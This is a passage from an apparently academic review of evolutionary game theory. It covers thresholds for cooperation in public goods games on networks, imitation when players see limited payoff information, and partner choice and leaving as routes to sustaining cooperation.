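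The critical r is the value above which weak selection favours contributors. On a long circle, one can find it by comparing the players at a border.

Under death-birth updating, if the border free-rider dies, the border contributor competes with the inner free-rider. The contributor's payoff is 2r − 3 and the free-rider's is r/3, so the contributor earns more if r exceeds 9/5. The condition is the same if the border contributor dies. Under pairwise comparison, the border contributor competes with the border free-rider, whose payoff is r, so the contributor earns more only if r exceeds 3.

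Wang and Su (2024), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, give the general formulas for regular graphs. Under pairwise comparison and birth-death updating, the critical r is

(N − 1)G/(N − G),

which approaches G in a large population. Under death-birth updating in a large population, it is

G²/[(G − 2)T + G + 2],

where T is the clustering coefficient, the fraction of pairs of a player's neighbours who are also neighbours of each other.

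The first formula gives the same r that contributors need when groups form at random in a well-mixed population of N, so a regular graph doesn't help contributors under pairwise comparison or birth-death updating. Death-birth updating lowers the critical r on a regular graph. With this rule, on a square grid with four neighbours per player, it is 25/7, or about 3.57, compared with 5 for random groups in a large population.

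As in a single game, contributing raises a player's own payoff once r exceeds G. Under the first two rules, selection therefore favours contributors only when they are no longer altruists in the strong sense. Under death-birth updating on the grid, selection favours contributors even when r is between 3.57 and 5, where contributing lowers their own payoff.

### Group size and clustering

The death-birth formula is easier to understand in terms of where the good goes. In *Spatial dilemmas of diffusible public goods*, Allen, Gore and Nowak (2013) studied chemicals that microbes release and that spread to other cells. They found that the success of cooperation depends on the share of the good that a producer keeps and the average share that its neighbours receive. For contributors to succeed in a large regular population with death-birth updating, r times the sum of the producer's share and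 one neighbour's share must exceed 1.

On the circle, a contributor gets back 1/3 of what its payments produce, and each neighbour gets 2/9. The contributor's share and one neighbour's share add up to 5/9, which gives the threshold of 9/5. On the grid with four neighbours, the contributor gets back 1/5. Each neighbour belongs to two of the contributor's five games and gets 2/25, so the same sum is 7/25.

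| Graph | Group size G | Clustering T | Critical r, death-birth | Critical r divided by G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 3 | 0 | 1.80 | 0.60 |
| Square grid, 4 neighbours | 5 | 0 | 3.57 | 0.71 |
| Circle, 2 neighbours on each side | 5 | 1/2 | 2.94 | 0.59 |
| Graph with 8 neighbours and no triangles | 9 | 0 | 7.36 | 0.82 |
| Square grid, 8 neighbours | 9 | 3/7 | 5.79 | 0.64 |
| Graph with 20 neighbours and no triangles | 21 | 0 | 19.17 | 0.91 |

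In networks without triangles, larger groups raise the critical r and bring it closer to G. Each neighbour still shares only two games with the contributor, so it receives a smaller part of what the contributor provides as groups grow.

Triangles help because they keep more of the public good near the contributor. If two of a contributor's neighbours are also neighbours of each other, each joins the game the other organises and so shares one more game with the contributor. In donation games on regular graphs, triangles did not change the threshold. Wang and colleagues likewise link the role of clustering in public goods games to second neighbours' influence on payoffs.

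Wang and Su also started with 100 players on a circle, each with two neighbours on either side, and randomly rewired some of the links. The critical r rose as rewiring broke up the triangles, but the effect was notable only under death-birth updating.

In simulations with stronger selection, group size has mixed effects. *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games* (2009) reports that larger groups on a square lattice sustain some cooperation at a lower ratio of r to G, but need a slightly higher ratio for contributors to take over completely. In simulations that Perc and colleagues review, groups of 301 let clusters of contributors beat free-riders even at very low r. But as free-riders became rare, they earned so much from these large groups that they could invade the clusters again.

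These findings need not conflict with the formulas. The simulations usually start with half the population contributing and measure how many contributors remain, whereas the critical r concerns a lone contributor's chance of taking over.

### Playing with only some neighbours

Under death-birth updating, second neighbours compete for the same empty places, so a contributor that benefits them is helping its rivals. Han, Chen and Szolnoki (2024), in *When selection pays*, analysed a model without this effect. Each player forms groups of n with n − 1 of its k neighbours, in every possible combination, and its payoff comes only from the groups it forms. In a large population with death-birth updating, the critical r is

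kn/(k + n − 1).

With eight neighbours, this gives 4.5 for groups of nine, 3.33 for groups of five and 1.78 for pairs. Overlapping groups on a grid with eight neighbours need 5.79. Han and colleagues instead compare their results with 7.36, because the formula they use for overlapping groups ignores triangles. This comparison overstates their model's advantage on that grid.

They conclude that cooperation evolves more easily in smaller groups. But the well-mixed threshold also falls as groups shrink, from 9 to 5 to 2, because contributors in small groups get back more of what they contribute. Relative to that threshold, the graph helps most in the largest groups, where it halves the required r, compared with a reduction of only a ninth for pairs.

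The formula is b/c > k in another form. Only direct neighbours affect a player's payoff in this model, so each game is again equivalent to a set of donation games, each with a benefit of rc/n and a cost of (c − rc/n)/(n − 1). Substituting these into b/c > k gives the critical r. Han and colleagues derived the result with an approximation that leaves out triangles, but the equivalence shows that triangles make no difference here.

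The model calculates payoffs in a slightly artificial way. A player who contributes to a neighbour's group adds to that neighbour's payoff, but the player's own payoff includes neither the cost of the contribution nor a share of that group's pot.

### Thresholds for any network

Wang and Su build on the meeting times that Allen and colleagues used for donation games to study networks where players have different numbers of neighbours. They use these times to calculate how often one member of a pair contributes when the other does not, and how much more the contributor then receives from all its games for each unit of r. The critical r is the first quantity divided by the second, averaged over likely rivals.

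The rivals are one step apart under pairwise comparison and two steps apart under death-birth updating. Birth-death updating needs its own meeting times because neighbours' offspring replace some players more often than others, even when payoffs make no difference. On a star, for example, they replace the hub far more often than any one outer player. A computer can solve all these equations in polynomial time.

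Wang and Su applied the method to all 12,111 connected networks of three to eight players. The critical r was positive and no higher than 30 on about 99% of them under each of the three update rules. Fully connected networks were the only ones on which no r was large enough. In the donation game, no benefit was large enough on any of the networks under pairwise comparison or birth-death updating, and none was large enough on 51.52% of them under death-birth updating.

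Wang and Su call this a fundamental advantage of public goods games, but the comparison with donation games is misleading. No group on these networks has more than eight members, so at r = 30 a player gets back at least 3.75 units for every unit they contribute. In a donation game, giving always lowers the donor's own payoff, however large b is.

Wang and Su acknowledge that there may be no dilemma once r exceeds the group size, but reply that contributors still fail on a fully connected network, where free-riders always earn more. This is correct, but it shows that some networks can block behaviour that benefits the individual, not that other networks sustain altruism.

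The star network illustrates the problem. No benefit is large enough to favour cooperation on a star in the donation game, but the critical r in the public goods game is 4 under death-birth updating and approaches 4 on large stars under the other two rules. Each leaf, or outer player, joins its own two-player game and the hub's game. Under death-birth updating, leaves compete only with one another for the hub's place, and all receive the same share of the hub's game. A leaf that contributes gives 2 in total and gets an extra r/2 from its own game, so it does better than a free-riding leaf if r exceeds 4. But the leaf also gets back a little of its contribution to the hub's game, so at r = 4 contributing already raises its own payoff.

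Two large stars with linked hubs give stronger evidence that network structure can sustain altruism. The critical r is 8/3 under pairwise comparison and 20/11 under death-birth updating. A leaf needs an r of about 4 to profit from its own contributions, so leaves that contribute below that value are altruists in the strong sense. Pairwise comparison never favours this kind of altruism on a regular graph.

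Wang and Su also calculated thresholds for four real networks: alliances among 16 tribes in New Guinea, 29 Australian pupils' preferred work partners, a Florida food web and physical contact among 17 barn swallows. The critical r was between 1.37 and 2.33 times the average number of neighbours. For the tribes, that is about 13 to 17, in groups that average about eight members. Averaged over a whole network, contributors get back more than they give once r exceeds the average group size, so selection would favour contributing among the tribes only when the average contributor already gained from it. Wang and Su conclude that networks alone cannot fully explain cooperation in such populations.

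### Unequal numbers of neighbours

*Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* (2019) distinguishes goods whose costs and benefits are fixed from goods whose costs and benefits grow with the number of recipients. This distinction matters when players have different numbers of neighbours, but it only rescales the payoffs if everyone has the same number.

In 2008, Santos and co-authors compared two contribution rules. Contributors either gave a fixed amount to every game or split a fixed total equally among their games. Perc and colleagues report that unequal numbers of neighbours greatly helped contributors only when they split the total. Contributors could then survive with r at 0.3 times the average group size, less than half the critical value on lattices. They took over completely at values of r too low for any contributors to survive on regular networks.

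A star with nine leaves shows why splitting helps. Suppose the hub and two leaves contribute, and r is 1.5.

| Payment rule | Contributing hub's payoff | Free-riding leaf's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Each contributor pays 1 in every game | −1.3 | 1.2 |
| Each contributor splits 1 among its games | 0.59 | 0.24 |

Under the first rule, the hub contributes 10 and free-riding leaves have no reason to copy it. Under the second, the hub contributes 1 in total, or 0.1 per game, while each contributing leaf contributes 0.5 to the game it organises with the hub. The hub now earns more than the free-riding leaves, so they may copy it.

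This advantage depends on the hub keeping its total payoff from many games. Wang and Su mostly use the average payoff per game, with a fixed payment in each. On their networks of 100 players, a moderately unequal distribution of neighbours lowered the critical r slightly and a very unequal one raised it. Unequal networks therefore don't always help contributors.

The arrangement of links matters too. Perc and colleagues report that contributors did worse when players with many neighbours tended to be linked to one another, and better when the players with the fewest neighbours paid the most.

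### Which simulation results theory can explain

For many years, researchers studied these games mainly by simulation, and the theory still covers only part of what they found. *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs* (Peña, Wu and colleagues, 2016) derives an exact condition for multiplayer games on circles and approximate conditions for other regular graphs, including for nonlinear games. The approximations matched simulations on random regular graphs but differed systematically from them on graphs with many loops, such as lattices. *Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations* (2025) extends the analysis of overlapping groups to players who can contribute any amount within a range.

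*Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game* (Takiguchi and Nemoto, 2026) explains some of the sudden changes in simulations. Its equations track how many players of each type have zero, one, two or more contributing neighbours. Players imitate by pairwise comparison, and each player's payoff comes only from the game it organises.

Suppose each player has four neighbours and always copies a randomly chosen neighbour who earned more. If a contributor's group contains d more contributors than a free-rider's group, the contributor earns more when rd/5 exceeds 1. Since d is a whole number, the ranking of payoffs changes only when r passes 5, 5/2, 5/3 and so on. In simulations with 100,000 players, half of whom started as contributors, contributors began to survive at r = 2.5, and their share jumped again at r = 5.

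Even above 5, a few free-riders remained. A lone free-rider earns more than its neighbours, so one of them copies it. The two adjacent free-riders then earn less than the contributors around them, and one soon switches back. These groups are much like the blinkers on the circle, except that they drift around the network and merge when they meet. Takiguchi and Nemoto show that the number of groups falls roughly in inverse proportion to time until only one is left.

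When imitation is very noisy (weak selection), the two types no longer coexist, and the boundary between full free-riding and full contribution is r = 5, as Wang and Su's formula for pairwise comparison predicts in a large population. With no noise, contributors can survive at r = 2.5, so pairwise comparison is less unfavorable to altruism than the weak-selection results suggest. At intermediate noise levels, the equations mostly agree with simulations but do not reproduce a sharp boundary near r = 4.

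Because Takiguchi and Nemoto leave out the games that neighbours organise, their results don't fully explain simulations with overlapping groups. Perc and colleagues report that in those simulations, contributors survive at the lowest r when there is no noise, whether or not the lattice has triangles. In pairwise games on lattices without triangles, by contrast, some noise helps. The usual explanation is that shared groups effectively link players who are not neighbours, but there is no formula for the boundaries.

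Groups that change over time are less well understood. In *Cooperation in public goods game on square lattices with agents changing interaction*, Miszczak (2025) simulated players who sometimes switch to a new group of partners, regardless of how those partners behave. Switching made it easier for cooperation to emerge, but made it harder when a large share of players switched. These results come from simulation alone.

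Most of these models also give players a lot of information about payoffs. On the circle with overlapping groups, a player takes part in only two of its neighbour's three games but knows what the neighbour earned in all three when deciding whether to imitate that neighbour.

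## Imitation when players see only their partner's payoff

Players who copy successful neighbours usually know more about those neighbours than they could learn by playing with them. On the circle, the egoist at a border converted partly because the altruist next to it had earned 0.6. That altruist received benefits only from a second altruist, whom the egoist never met. On a square grid, a player who updates by the death-birth rule uses the results of 16 games but takes part in only four of them. These models assume that this information is free and accurate.

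If players instead see only their own matches, the egoist at the border sees that it received 1 from the altruist and that the altruist got nothing back, so it has no reason to copy the altruist.

### Comparing only with one's partner

Bilancini and colleagues call this kind of learning *pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics*. Players in a very large population form pairs and play a game. Each player can then compare their payoff only with their partner's from that game, and may adopt the partner's strategy. When two strategies meet and one earns more, players must be more likely to switch to that strategy than away from it. Bilancini and colleagues consider this reasonable where the same physical, social or cultural barriers limit both whom people interact with and whom they can observe.

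Two players with the same strategy have nothing to copy from each other, so only mixed pairs can change. Let M be the number of mixed pairs divided by the size of the population. Let φ be the probability that a mixed pair turns into two defectors, minus the probability that it turns into two cooperators. The share of cooperators, x, then changes at the rate

dx/dt = −Mφ.

A strategy is *supreme* if it earns more than any other strategy whenever the two meet. Defection is supreme in the donation game, because a defector who meets a cooperator gets b and the cooperator gets −c, so φ is positive. M is also positive as long as both types exist, because the model assumes that some cooperators and defectors always meet. Cooperators therefore decline whenever there are any defectors, and they cannot level off at a positive share because M and φ would still be positive there. The population ends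 up with no cooperators unless it started with no defectors. Bilancini and colleagues prove more generally that, with any number of strategies, a supreme strategy takes over from any starting point at which somebody already plays it.

### Why assortment only slows the decline

With an assortativity index of a, the number of mixed pairs per player is M = (1 − a)x(1 − x). If the chance of switching is proportional to the difference in payoffs, which is b + c in a mixed pair, then with a suitable unit of time

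dx/dt = −(1 − a)(b + c)x(1 − x).

When players compare themselves with the population at large, the equation is dx/dt = x(1 − x)(ab − c), and enough assortment makes the right-hand side positive. When they see only their partner's payoff, the right-hand side is negative, and a higher assortment index a only brings it closer to zero. A larger benefit makes cooperation decline faster, because it goes to the partner with whom the cooperator is compared.

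Take 2,000 players, half of them cooperators, with b = 3, c = 1 and a = 0.9.

| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Payoffs | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 475 | 2 and 2 | None |
| Two defectors | 475 | 0 and 0 | None |
| A cooperator and a defector | 50 | −1 and 3 | The cooperator may defect |

Cooperators earn 1.85 on average and defectors earn 0.15, but no defector sees a cooperator doing well. Of the 1,000 defectors, 950 see another defector who also earned nothing, and the other 50 see a cooperator who lost 1. The 50 cooperators in mixed pairs each see a defector who earned 4 more than they did.

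Suppose cooperators in mixed pairs switch to defecting at a rate of one per unit of time. If 90% of players are matched with their own type and the rest at random, cooperators' share of the population falls from 50% to 1% in about 46 units, compared with about 4.6 under fully random matching. Complete assortment would stop the decline, but only because the two types would never meet.

Players in the model compare themselves only with their current partner, so they don't take their own past payoffs into account. If a player's partners change with its type, a cooperator who switches in this example will see its own average payoff drop from 1.85 to 0.15. A player who remembered its earlier payoff might regret the change.

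### Other games

Free-riding can spread under this rule even when contributing is in the player's own interest. Consider a public goods game for two players with r = 3 and c = 1. If both contribute, each earns 2. If one contributes, the contributor earns 0.5 and the free-rider earns 1.5. If neither contributes, both get nothing. A player therefore earns more by contributing, whatever the partner does. Yet the free-rider earns more than the contributor in every mixed pair, so players who compare themselves only with their partner all end up free-riding.

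In standard evolutionary models where better-paid strategies always grow faster, a strategy that is always worse for its user dies out. Bilancini and colleagues show that such a strategy can take over when players see only their partner's payoff. Uncooperative behavior also takes over in some games where ordinary imitation would preserve cooperation. In the Hawk–Dove game, which ranks payoffs in the same order as the snowdrift game, everyone ends up aggressive. In a game where two people's output depends on the lower of their two efforts, everyone ends up making the least possible effort, because the lazier partner always earns more.

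Harming others can spread for the same reason. If a player can give up 1 to make the partner lose 3, a player who does so ends up 2 ahead of a partner who does not. Players copy the partner who is ahead, so eventually everyone does harm and each loses 4.

Comparing oneself only with one's partner can also help a population. Suppose two players of type A earn 2 each when matched, and two of type B earn 3 each. When A meets B, A earns 0 and B earns 1. In a population made up almost entirely of A, players of type B earn about 1 on average and players of type A about 2, so B disappears if everyone compares payoffs across the population. If players compare themselves only with their partners, B takes over because it earns more than A whenever they meet, and everyone becomes better off. This kind of comparison favors types that earn more than their partners, whether or not they earn much overall.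 Bilancini and colleagues give a similar example.

### How robust is the result?

Bilancini and colleagues checked whether their result holds when payoffs are uncertain. It does if the supreme strategy earns more in every possible state of the world. If the chance of switching is proportional to the difference in payoffs, the strategy only has to earn more on average.

They also let players sometimes revise by a different rule. Suppose players use the other rule with probability ε and otherwise compare themselves with their partner. Defection still takes over if ε is below

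φ/(1 + φ),

where φ takes its lowest value over all possible shares of cooperators. If cooperators always copy a partner who earned more, φ is 1 and players can use the other rule up to half the time. If they do so only one time in five, the limit is 1/6. These limits hold even if the other rule turns every mixed pair into two cooperators.

This result is limited because, in this extension, the other rule also changes only mixed pairs. It does not cover a defector who plays with another defector and then learns that a cooperator elsewhere is doing well. In the example with 2,000 players, these defectors have the most to learn.

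To see how much difference this makes, suppose a share e of all comparisons is with a random member of the population and the rest are with the player's partner. If the chance of switching is proportional to the difference in payoffs in both cases, cooperators increase when

e(ab − c) > (1 − e)(1 − a)(b + c).

Assortment cannot make cooperators increase when players see only their partners' payoffs, but strong assortment can if a modest share of comparisons are with random members of the population. With b = 3, c = 1 and a = 0.9, that share must exceed 19%. With a = 1/2, it must exceed 80%. If a is below 1/3, cooperators do not increase even when every comparison is with a random member of the population, because ab is less than c.

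### Seeing what partners earn elsewhere

Players who can see what their partners earn from other people get outside information without observing strangers. Gracia-Lázaro, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2014), in *Inter-groups information exchange drives Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, simulated 1,000 players who each belonged to several groups, and each group played a linear public goods game. A player then picked one of their groups and a random member of it, and was more likely to copy that member if the member had earned more. In this comparison, earnings from the shared group counted in full, while earnings from all other groups were multiplied by a weight α between 0 and 1.

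When α was 0, contributors died out at every value of r. Within a group, free-riders always earn more than contributors. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues compare this case to a well-mixed population, but it is harsher for contributors, who take over under random mixing once r exceeds the group size.

When α was 1, contributors could take over if r was high enough. In groups of ten where some players belonged to many more groups than others, the threshold for r was about 0.9 times the group size if contributors gave a fixed amount to every group, and about 0.7 times if they split a fixed total among their groups. The threshold rose as α fell, but only slowly until α was close to zero.

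Even a small weight α on earnings from other groups can be enough to make a contributor look more successful than a free-rider, because the contributor's loss in the shared group is fixed while earnings elsewhere add up. Suppose groups have five members, r is 3 and each contributor pays 1. In a group with three contributors, each contributor earns 0.8 and each free-rider earns 1.8. Suppose one of these contributors also belongs to nine groups where everybody contributes, earning 2 in each, while one of the free-riders belongs to nine groups where nobody contributes, earning nothing. The contributor looks more successful if 18α is more than 1, so a weight of 6% is enough. If each had only one other group, the weight would have to be more than 50%.

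Real differences between groups are rarely this extreme, and their cause depends on the network. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues attribute much of the contributors' success to players who belong to many groups. Others copy these players because they earn a lot. A free-rider in this position earns less once the other members of its groups copy it, while a contributor earns more. In a second set of simulations, every player belonged to ten groups but the groups varied in size. The required r was higher for most values of α, and contributors seem to have spread from small groups where everyone happened to contribute.

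Another problem with the weight α is that it reduces a player's own earnings from other groups as well as those of the person they compare themselves with, although people normally know their own earnings. The simulations therefore measure how much players take outside earnings into account, which may differ from how much they can see.

### Seeing more neighbours

A player might see more people instead of more of each partner's income. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Populations with a Local Interaction Structure* (1996), Eshel, Sansone and Shaked separate an interaction neighbourhood, which determines a player's payoff, from a propagation neighbourhood, which contains the players it may imitate. They look for an unbeatable strategy, one that can repel any mutant. If such a strategy exists, players who follow it act as if they were related to their neighbours, as described in *The emergence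 of kinship behavior in structured populations of unrelated individuals* (Shaked, Eshel and Sansone, 1999). How much they care about their neighbours depends on the sizes of the two neighbourhoods. The 1996 paper also concludes that more information makes it easier for altruism to develop, whereas Bilancini and colleagues found that players with very little information all defect.

A wider view can help cooperation, for example when players are arranged in a circle and each plays the donation game with the two nearest players on either side. All players revise at the same time, ignoring their own payoff and adopting the type that earned more on average among the neighbours they can see. Where a long run of cooperators meets a long run of defectors, players with a wider view see more of the inner cooperators, who earn the most, and more of the inner defectors, who earn the least. The second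 column of the table gives the b/c ratio above which every player who can see across the border chooses to cooperate.

| Players seen on each side | Required b/c at a border | Required b/c under weak selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.55 | 8 |

The last column, which applies the meeting-time method to a large population with death-birth updating, shows the opposite. Players who see farther also copy from farther away, which breaks up clusters of cooperators and scatters them among defectors. When payoffs have little influence on whom a player copies, nothing restores the clusters, so seeing farther hurts cooperators. Whether more information helps altruists therefore depends on how strongly players respond to what they see.

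A player can also have many neighbours but know the payoffs of only a few. Wang and colleagues studied this case by keeping the network fixed and varying s, the number of randomly chosen neighbours whose strategies and payoffs a player sees, and θ, the weight the player gives to their own payoff. The player divides the remaining weight, 1 − θ, equally among the neighbours they see. Death-birth updating is the special case in which s is the full number of neighbours and θ is 0, and pairwise comparison is the one in which s is 1 and θ is 1/2.

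For a large regular network with k neighbours per player, their formula for the donation game simplifies under weak selection to

b/c > k + [θ/(1 − θ)] × [2s(k − 1)/(s − 1)].

If players ignore their own payoff, the second term disappears and it makes no difference whether they see two neighbours or all of them. If they consider their own payoff, the number of neighbours they see matters a good deal. The table gives the exact thresholds for 100 players with four neighbours each.

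| Neighbours seen | Own payoff ignored | Own payoff counts as much as each neighbour's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payoffs have no effect | No benefit is enough |
| 2 | 4.26 | 11.47 |
| 3 | 4.26 | 7.74 |
| 4 | 4.26 | 6.56 |

Two kinds of comparison explain these figures. When players compare a neighbour's payoff with their own, as under pairwise comparison, a cooperator earns less on average than its rival because it has helped that rival. When players compare two neighbours with each other, as under death-birth updating, a cooperator can earn more than its rival. Seeing more neighbours increases the share of comparisons between neighbours, and giving one's own payoff more weight reduces it.

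Cooperation can also suffer when some players know more than others. Wang and colleagues simulated 100 players with five neighbours each, who saw three neighbours on average. If players took their own payoffs into account, cooperation generally did worse when some saw only one neighbour and others saw all five than when everyone saw three. This may be because, as the table shows, going from three neighbours to two raises the threshold by more than going from three to four lowers it, so the poorly informed players reduce cooperation more than the well-informed ones increase it.

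### An apparent exception in public goods games

For public goods games with overlapping groups, Wang and colleagues found that more information about neighbours can make contributing harder to sustain. This happens when the clustering coefficient is below

(k² + k + 2 − 2N)/[(N − 1)(k − 1)].

They explain that free-riders can easily exploit contributors through group interactions when there is little clustering. But a clustering coefficient cannot be negative, so the reversal requires k² + k + 2 > 2N. In a population of 100, players need at least 14 neighbours each. In a large population with a fixed number of neighbours, the reversal never occurs.

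The reversal occurs only where the required r exceeds the group size, so a contribution returns more to the contributor than they put in. With 100 players, 20 neighbours each and no triangles, the group size is 21, and contributors need an r of about 26.3 under pairwise comparison and 30.5 under death-birth updating. The exception therefore concerns only weak altruism. When a contribution returns less to the contributor than they put in, more information about neighbours' payoffs helps or makes no difference in this model.

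### What a player has to see

Assortment can work through imitation only if players see income that others earn from third parties. Cooperators who mostly meet other cooperators are better off because of what those others give them. A learner can respond to this advantage only by seeing at least some of that income and the strategy of the person who earned it.

Having more partners does not make up for the missing information. Suppose a player has ten partners but knows only what each of them earned from playing with that player. If the player cooperates, each defecting partner earns b and each cooperating partner earns b − c. If the player defects, they earn 0 and −c respectively. Either way, defecting partners earn c more than cooperating partners, so defection looks better even if the player ignores their own payoff. This holds for any number of partners and any degree of assortment.

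When players see a partner's whole income, cooperators can look successful, but that may not be enough to favour cooperation. Under pairwise comparison on a regular graph, a player sees everything a neighbour earned, yet weak selection still doesn't favour cooperation in the donation game because cooperators' help raises their rivals' payoffs. Learners avoid this problem if they compare only other players' payoffs and not their own, which is probably why so many successful models use death-birth updating.

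Altruism can survive in Hedlund's model because players see their immediate neighbours' whole payoffs, including the part that comes from players farther away. The good can therefore also benefit people who are not in a position to imitate its provider. A player who learns by imitation doesn't need to know in advance how anyone will behave, as someone choosing partners would.

### Does the argument apply to genes?

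An organism's number of offspring depends on its total payoff, including any part that other players did not observe. In the example with 2,000 players, if payoffs are numbers of extra offspring and the young compete across the whole population, cooperators with 1.85 will increase relative to defectors with 0.15. The condition ab > c then applies, and the argument from missing information does not hold.

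The same equations can still describe genes if partners compete for the same place. For example, two seedlings might share a gap in a forest that has room for only one adult tree. If one seedling helps the other grow, it improves the chances of its only rival. If related seedlings often shared a gap, helpers would face non-helpers in fewer gaps, but they would still be at a disadvantage in each of those gaps. This is an extreme form of the local competition that can cancel the benefits of living among relatives.

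Bilancini and colleagues suggest that their result may explain why cooperation can evolve on graphs under death-birth updating but not under birth-death updating. They argue that under birth-death updating, as in their own model, players interact and compete with the same individuals. They identify the right problem, that cooperators help their rivals, but the cooperator's disadvantage is larger in their model. On a regular graph with birth-death updating, what a cooperator receives from its other neighbours offsets the help it gives its rival, so it trails only by the cost of cooperating. In the pairwise model, the comparison excludes payoffs from third parties, so the cooperator trails by the benefit it gives as well as the cost.

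Eshel, Sansone and Shaked's model covers both imitation and inheritance. An individual may imitate someone in its propagation neighbourhood, or it may die and be replaced by the offspring of someone there. The size of this neighbourhood depends on how far individuals can see in the case of imitation, and on how far offspring travel in the case of inheritance. Under inheritance, a result about "more information" is therefore a result about wider dispersal.

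## Choosing, keeping and leaving partners

Cooperators need something to bring them together, no matter how strategies spread. In the models so far, this has been kinship, a fixed position or an index the modeller chose. Players can also sort themselves by choosing whom to deal with and leaving partners who defect.

Jonard (2002), in *On the Survival of Cooperation Under Different Matching Schemes*, compared five ways of forming pairs in the Prisoner's Dilemma: mean matching (playing against the population average), two variants of random matching, viscosity (limited mixing) and payoff-assortative matching, which pairs players who earned similar amounts. Jonard used the same kind of mutation counting that Eshel, Samuelson and Shaked applied to the circle. Payoff-assortative matching sustained significant amounts of cooperation.

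Sorting players by payoff can favor cooperators, even though exploiting a cooperator gives the highest payoff. Suppose two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. (This is the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, plus 1 for everyone.) All players are then ranked by their last payoff and paired with a neighbor in the ranking. Everyone who earned 4 or 1 defected, and everyone who earned 3 or 0 cooperated, so nearly every new pair contains two players of the same type. In these pairs, cooperators earn 3 and defectors earn 1.

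A lone defector among cooperators escapes this sorting. Nobody else earned 4, so its next partner is a cooperator who earned 3, and the defector earns 4 again. The last few defectors are a problem in many models of partner choice.

### Picking from several candidates

In the model of selective assortment mentioned earlier, a player picks one of its own type from m random candidates if it can. With the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, and a share x of cooperators, the formulas of Izquierdo and colleagues become

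cooperators' payoff = 3 − 3(1 − x)^m, and defectors' payoff = 1 + 3x^m.

If cooperators make up 10% of the population and each player sees ten candidates, a cooperator finds another cooperator 65% of the time. Cooperators then earn 1.95 on average and defectors earn 1.00. When cooperators reach 99%, they earn 3.00, but defectors earn 3.71, because most of them see only cooperators.

Izquierdo and colleagues extend the model to games with more than two strategies. If players see enough candidate partners, most starting populations end up mainly playing the strategy that earns the most against itself, even if a few players of other types can still profit.

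The model counts only the payoff from the match that a player starts. This matters when one type is rare and many players want it, because each member of that type then gets many approaches that the model doesn't count.

A more serious problem is the assumption that defectors look for other defectors. Izquierdo and colleagues also give formulas for players who prefer the opposite type, and a defector trying to maximize its own payoff would follow that rule. It would then earn 4 − 3(1 − x)^m, exactly 1 more than a cooperator who looks for cooperators, whatever m and x are. Both types would find cooperators equally often, so the assortativity index would be zero and one-sided choice would give cooperators no advantage over defectors.

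### When both sides must agree

Cooperators can do better if they can refuse a match. Suppose that everyone still prefers cooperators, but a pair forms only if both players agree, and a player without a partner earns 1, the same as from mutual defection. Cooperators turn defectors down, because playing with one would earn them 0. A cooperator now earns 3 if another cooperator is among its m candidates and 1 otherwise, while a defector always earns 1.

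The table shows the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors, in that order, when each player sees ten candidates.

| Matching rule | 10% cooperators | 50% cooperators | 99% cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each picks its own type | 1.95 and 1.00 | 3.00 and 1.00 | 3.00 and 3.71 |
| Everyone picks cooperators, who cannot refuse | 1.95 and 2.95 | 3.00 and 4.00 | 3.00 and 4.00 |
| Everyone prefers cooperators, who can refuse | 2.30 and 1.00 | 3.00 and 1.00 | 3.00 and 1.00 |

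When players can refuse partners, cooperators earn (b − c)[1 − (1 − x)^m] more than defectors, which is positive whenever b exceeds c and there are other cooperators to meet. Even with m = 1, when players meet at random and can only accept or decline, cooperators earn (b − c)x more. The lone defector no longer gains anything, so full cooperation is stable against it.

The result is this strong partly because a player without a partner earns no less than one in mutual defection. If being alone earns 0.5 instead of 1, rare cooperators suffer from being choosy while defectors readily accept one another. Cooperators must then start above 1/6 of the population with one candidate each, but about 2% is enough with ten.

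Choosiness can also decline. When everyone cooperates, a cooperator who would accept anybody earns as much as one who would refuse defectors, so undiscriminating cooperators can become common by chance. With one candidate per player, a lone defector earns more than 3 once undiscriminating cooperators exceed two-thirds of the population. Having more candidates helps cooperators find one another, but it also lowers this threshold. With ten candidates, it is about 10%, because the defector needs to find only one player who will accept it.

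A link that two players agree to may not be good for everyone else. Bayer (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable networks*, studies links that need both sides' consent, with an assumed index of assortativity. In a standard model of co-authorship, each new collaboration takes time away from existing ones, and the most efficient arrangement is for researchers to work in exclusive pairs. But the only evolutionarily stable network is the least efficient one, in which everybody works with everybody. The donation game is an unusually favourable case for mutual consent because refusing a link protects the cooperator, denies the defector a benefit and affects nobody outside the pair.

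### Leaving a partner who defects

Players can refuse to partner with defectors only if they can identify them beforehand. *Leave and let leave* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo, 2014) shows that cooperation can survive without this knowledge if partnerships can last and players are free to leave them.

In each round of the model, single players meet at random and form pairs, while existing pairs stay together. Everyone plays the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player then stays or leaves according to what its partner just did, and either player can end the partnership alone. Finally, each player dies with a fixed probability. Newcomers replace the dead, and each copies the strategy of a player chosen from the population with probability proportional to that player's latest payoff.

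A strategy specifies whether to cooperate, whether to stay with a cooperator and whether to stay with a defector, so there are eight strategies. The important one cooperates, stays with cooperators and leaves defectors. When two players with this strategy meet, they stay together until one dies. If a player with this strategy meets a defector, it loses one round and returns to the pool of singles. Cooperators therefore spend more of their lives with other cooperators than defectors do, even though every new pair forms at random.

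The search takes time, so it pays off only if players live long enough. For the donation game, the condition that Izquierdo and colleagues derive simplifies to

expected lifetime ≥ (b + c)/(√b − √c)² rounds.

With b = 3 and c = 1, players must expect to live at least 7.5 rounds. The minimum is 2.4 rounds if b is 10 and about 50 if b is 1.5. The values in the table come from the formulas for the stable mixture of cooperators and defectors when b = 3, c = 1 and mutations are very rare.

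| Expected lifetime in rounds | Cooperators among singles | Cooperators in the population | Players in pairs where both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 43% | 64% | 49% |
| 10 | 51% | 77% | 65% |
| 20 | 61% | 91% | 86% |
| 50 | 65% | 97% | 95% |

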